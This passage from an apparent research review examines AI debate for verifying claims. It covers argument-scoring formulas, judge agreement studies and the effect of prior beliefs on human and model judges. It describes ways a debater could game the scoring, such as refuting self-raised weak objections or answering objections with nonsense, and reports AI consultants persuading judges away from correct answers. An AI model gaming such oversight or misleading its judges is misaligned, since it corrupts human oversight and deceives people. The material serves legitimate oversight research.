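### Adding scores

Newer systems give each argument a score between 0 and 1. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), as described in *MArgE* (2025), uses a single language model to check a claim. The model writes arguments for and against the claim, then arguments for and against those, and each argument gets a base score. A formula then adjusts each argument's score based on the arguments that support or attack it. The system calls the claim true if the claim's final score is at least 0.5. *MArgE* extends the method to several models, and *ART* (2026) assigns supporting, attacking and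 judging to separate roles in a tournament.

*PeerArg* (2024) uses two formulas. The first, DF-QuAD, multiplies an argument's base score by one minus the strength of its attacker. If the argument also has a supporter, the difference between the two strengths moves its score towards 1 or 0. The second formula treats the arguments as a small neural network. It adds the strength of each supporter, subtracts the strength of each attacker, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

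To see how much the choice matters, leave out the user's report and give the remaining arguments these base scores:

- The program sorts every list correctly: 0.5
- It passed 500 tests (supports the claim): 0.6
- An error log records a crash (attacks the claim): 0.7
- The log comes from an earlier version (attacks the argument from the log): 0.9

The table shows the claim's final score, depending on how the model scores Bob's false reply about the date.

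| Bob's reply | DF-QuAD | Neural-network formula |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| False reply with a base score of 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| False reply with a base score of 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

In the second row, the two formulas give opposite verdicts for the same arguments and scores. The single-model system's threshold of 0.5 is also somewhat arbitrary, since it was set without tuning or testing.

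In the last row, the model gives Bob's weak reply a low score, and the claim stays well above the threshold under DF-QuAD. The verdict is right because the model scored the reply correctly, and a judge reading the transcript would also have to assess the reply correctly. With the calculation, though, anyone can see which score decided the result and correct it.

In the single-model system, one model writes both sides and has no reason to favour either. Its accuracy would be weak evidence about debates between models trained to win, because those models would learn to write arguments that get high base scores.

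### Do judges agree on the links?

Model judges often disagree when they rank all the arguments in a debate. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, asked them a narrower question about each pair of arguments: how strongly does the first attack the second? Their software, also called GRASP, then calculates the strength of each argument as

(1 + β × total strength of its defenders) / (1 + α × total strength of its attackers).

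A defender is an argument that attacks one of the attackers. Stronger links count for more, and α and β set the weight of attack and defence. The software recalculates all the strengths until they stop changing, then ranks the arguments.

In the experiment, five models wrote 7,000 arguments for 300 debates on 50 policy questions, and six other models judged them. When the judges ranked the arguments directly, two judges typically disagreed on the order of a third of the pairs. With GRASP, they disagreed on 19%. When the judges were instead told to rank arguments by how well they withstood attack, they disagreed on 30% of pairs if the models had written the arguments separately and 47% if they had written them as a debate, close to the 50% expected from random rankings.

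In one debate about whether police should need a warrant for searches, direct ranking put the same argument anywhere from 5th to 20th out of 20. Under GRASP, five judges ranked it first and the sixth ranked it second.

These results measure agreement, and a rule that ranked arguments by length would produce perfect agreement. The policy questions have no answer key, and Misra and colleagues say that GRASP does not measure factuality. Its scores are also only weakly related to how convincing people find an argument.

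The results suggest that models are more consistent about which arguments conflict than about which are best. A typed protocol could use this ability to record which argument each challenge targets. But when Misra and colleagues kept only the strong attacks in one debate, the judges' maps differed quite a bit from one another. Dung's method needs a yes or no for every attack, so judges who disagree about the attacks could get different winners.

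Under this formula, an argument can gain from objections that someone answers, so a debater could raise weak objections to its own claim and refute them. With the settings from the experiment (α = 1 and β = 0.6) and every attack at full strength, Alice's argument A has two attackers but scores 1.10 before Bob's false reply, more than the 1.00 that D scores with no attackers. After the reply, A scores 0.51.

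Misra and colleagues also define a yes-or-no test, which an argument passes if each of its attackers is attacked in turn, even by an argument that doesn't survive. A passes this test even after Bob's false reply, because D still attacks B and C. Here the result happens to favour the true claim, but a debater could also get an argument to pass by answering every objection with nonsense.

The method needs a separate judgment for every ordered pair of arguments, so long debates take a lot of work. A debate with 20 arguments needs 380 judgments, and one with 40 needs 1,560.

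### When the debater decides whether it has lost

Robinson and colleagues ran 192 debates among students and AI systems on a platform called PERSUASIO and compared a rule-based result with readers' impressions. They ranked the debaters by persuasiveness using 9,702 comparisons of four-turn excerpts, made by 3,234 people. Each comparison paired two speakers from different debates who argued for the same political side.

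Readers ranked every AI system above every student for persuasiveness, but a student came first for formal wins. That student was only 15th for persuasiveness, and the student ranked last for persuasiveness came tenth for formal wins. Robinson and colleagues write that people held six of the top ten places in the formal ranking, although their table shows five. The two rankings ordered 38% of all pairs of debaters differently.

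Robinson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between fluent rhetoric and logical strength, but PERSUASIO doesn't check whether an argument is logically sound. A debater lost only by giving in. Each AI debater assessed whether it had given in, and GPT-4o assessed this for the students from what they wrote. The prompts also described concessions and retractions as the least persuasive moves.

A debate ended in a draw after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes when a person took part, and each side got half a win. A debater that never conceded therefore got at least half a win from every debate, so the formal ranking partly measures stubbornness and is weak evidence that people argue more logically than models.

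Mislabelled moves add to the uncertainty. On a test set of 60 sentences, the labelling models reached a macro-F1 of only about 0.6. They often confused a "why" challenge with a neutral question, and when Robinson and colleagues removed the "why" sentences, GPT-4o's score rose to about 0.77. Mistaking a polite remark for a concession would be a worse error than this one, because it could end the debate.

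The readers' ranking has problems too. An excerpt of four turns can leave out the concession that decided the debate. Individual readers also agreed only slightly, scoring 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The overall ranking was still stable across most groups of readers.

The debates had no correct answer, so neither ranking shows which kind of verdict is more reliable. To find out, an experimenter would have to compare both kinds on questions with known answers.

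### What people already believe

A person who reads the transcript can reject a false statement that the software would have to accept. But people also judge arguments by what they already believe, and two experiments have measured this effect.

Carro and colleagues, whose debates made people more accurate, first asked each person about a general fact, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. The debaters then argued about a more specific one, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. The debater defending the false answer had to argue as if no reliable supersonic aircraft existed, and in one debate it objected that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". Its opponent pointed to Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976.

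The table shows people's accuracy on the specific question.

| General belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| False | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |

After reading a debate, 19 of the 92 participants changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and four changed from right to wrong. In consultancy, 16 of 80 changed to a right answer and 18 changed to a wrong one. People with a false belief seem to have gained most from debate, but they also had the most room to improve, and they still did worse than guessing. The gains within each group were not statistically significant on their own.

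Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate. After a debate, more confident people were still more likely to be right. Of the debate readers who rated their confidence at 75 or higher, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all debate readers in that analysis.

Combining several people's verdicts helped more than having people discuss the debate. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and the majority verdict was right 62.5% of the time. When other participants discussed a debate after reading it, their accuracy barely changed, but their confidence rose again.

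*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a subject on which people already had strong opinions, Covid-19. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 who were sceptical of vaccines and masks and thought the virus was man-made. They judged claims such as "Men often have higher levels of antibodies than women once exposed to COVID-19." GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

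| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Both groups gained about seven points from debate. Mainstream judges did much worse after consultancy, mainly because consultants arguing for wrong answers talked them out of right ones. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, mainstream judges abandoned it in about 60% of sessions and sceptical judges in 39%. The final gap between debate and consultancy was about 15 points for mainstream judges and about five for sceptical judges, though the five-point gap could be due to chance.

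Differences between the two groups of judges may explain part of this gap. All 68 participants did the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then invited 51 of them back for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had also practised the task, so they may have been better at assessing arguments, although their accuracy before each debate was only slightly higher than in the consultancy sessions. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% is safer evidence because it compares people's answers before and after the same debate.

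The two studies looked at different kinds of prior belief. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the general belief was a factual mistake that largely determined the specific answer, so correcting it could settle the question. General opinions about Covid did much less to determine people's answers about individual claims. Someone who trusts masks still has to work out whether cloth masks are worse than surgical ones, and the two groups were about equally accurate at the start. In both studies, people who heard both sides were less likely to give up a right answer than people who heard only one.

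### Model judges with beliefs

Carro and colleagues also gave model judges true or false general beliefs through their instructions. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after they read the debates.

| Judge | With a true belief | With a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% to 93.4% | 13.1% to 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% to 99.5% | 16.7% to 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% to 94.9% | 17.7% to 26.8% |
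| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% to 100% | 6.1% to 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% to 100% | 3.5% to 20.2% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, debate strengthened whichever belief the judge had, true or false. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected many false beliefs, and they were still wrong most of the time. But the judges had instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them good reasons. Some judges may have been playing the role, so these results are weaker evidence of how a model would revise its own mistake.

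The models' confidence was a poor indicator of their errors. In panels of one person and two models, the models' average confidence stayed between 84 and 89 out of 100, even for judges with false beliefs, who were right less than a third of the time. Claude's confidence fell after debates, but the other large models' confidence barely changed when they had no assigned belief. Judges with a false belief were less confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, because the right answers conflicted with the belief.

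Small models' accuracy also depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B, without an assigned belief, was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true answer came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 68% and 27%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect when tested with assigned beliefs.

Rahman and colleagues got better results from model judges with assigned beliefs. They gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and Covid opinions of their human participants, and it judged 78.5% of the debates correctly when the debaters knew these details and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a background it scored 69.8%, about the same as the human participants. The assigned opinions probably did less harm here because they didn't determine the answers.

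Only model judges assessed the claims about climate change. Their accuracy rose when a consultant defended the right answer and fell sharply when a consultant defended a wrong one, while debate gave steadier results. There were 146 true claims and 37 false ones, so a judge that called every claim true would have been right about 80% of the time.

### Which judges could use the labels

None of these studies showed judges the same debate with and without move labels. Rahman and colleagues came closest to using labels by telling debaters and consultants to mark key evidence and attach a web address. But debate and consultancy sessions both had these marks, so comparing them can't show whether the marks helped.

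One of their prompts for model judges said that evidence needed both a mark and an address to count as verified. A debater could meet that requirement by citing a page of misinformation. "Verified" meant more in the work of Khan and colleagues, whose quotation checker compared each quotation with the story.

Software depends most on labels, because it can't compute a result without knowing what each move does and which argument it answers. It is also the most vulnerable to wrong labels, since one mislabelled concession can decide a debate. Small models that favour the first argument might benefit indirectly if they assessed arguments in pairs and software combined the results, but they would still have to recognise a real attack.

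The most useful label for a judge that reads the debate is probably one that marks a challenge as unanswered. A strong model that checks arguments for itself could use it to decide where to look first. Judges that treat a critic's claims as testimony, like the weaker ones tested by Elasky and colleagues, might take the same label as proof that the challenge is right. People could make the same mistake, since a single adviser made them more confident when they had learned nothing.

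A protocol could reduce this risk by using the computed result to show the judge what to check. In the dispute about the sorting program, the software would report that Alice loses only because nobody has answered E. The judge would then only need to find out what the date on two files means. If the judge rejected E, the software would restore Alice's win.
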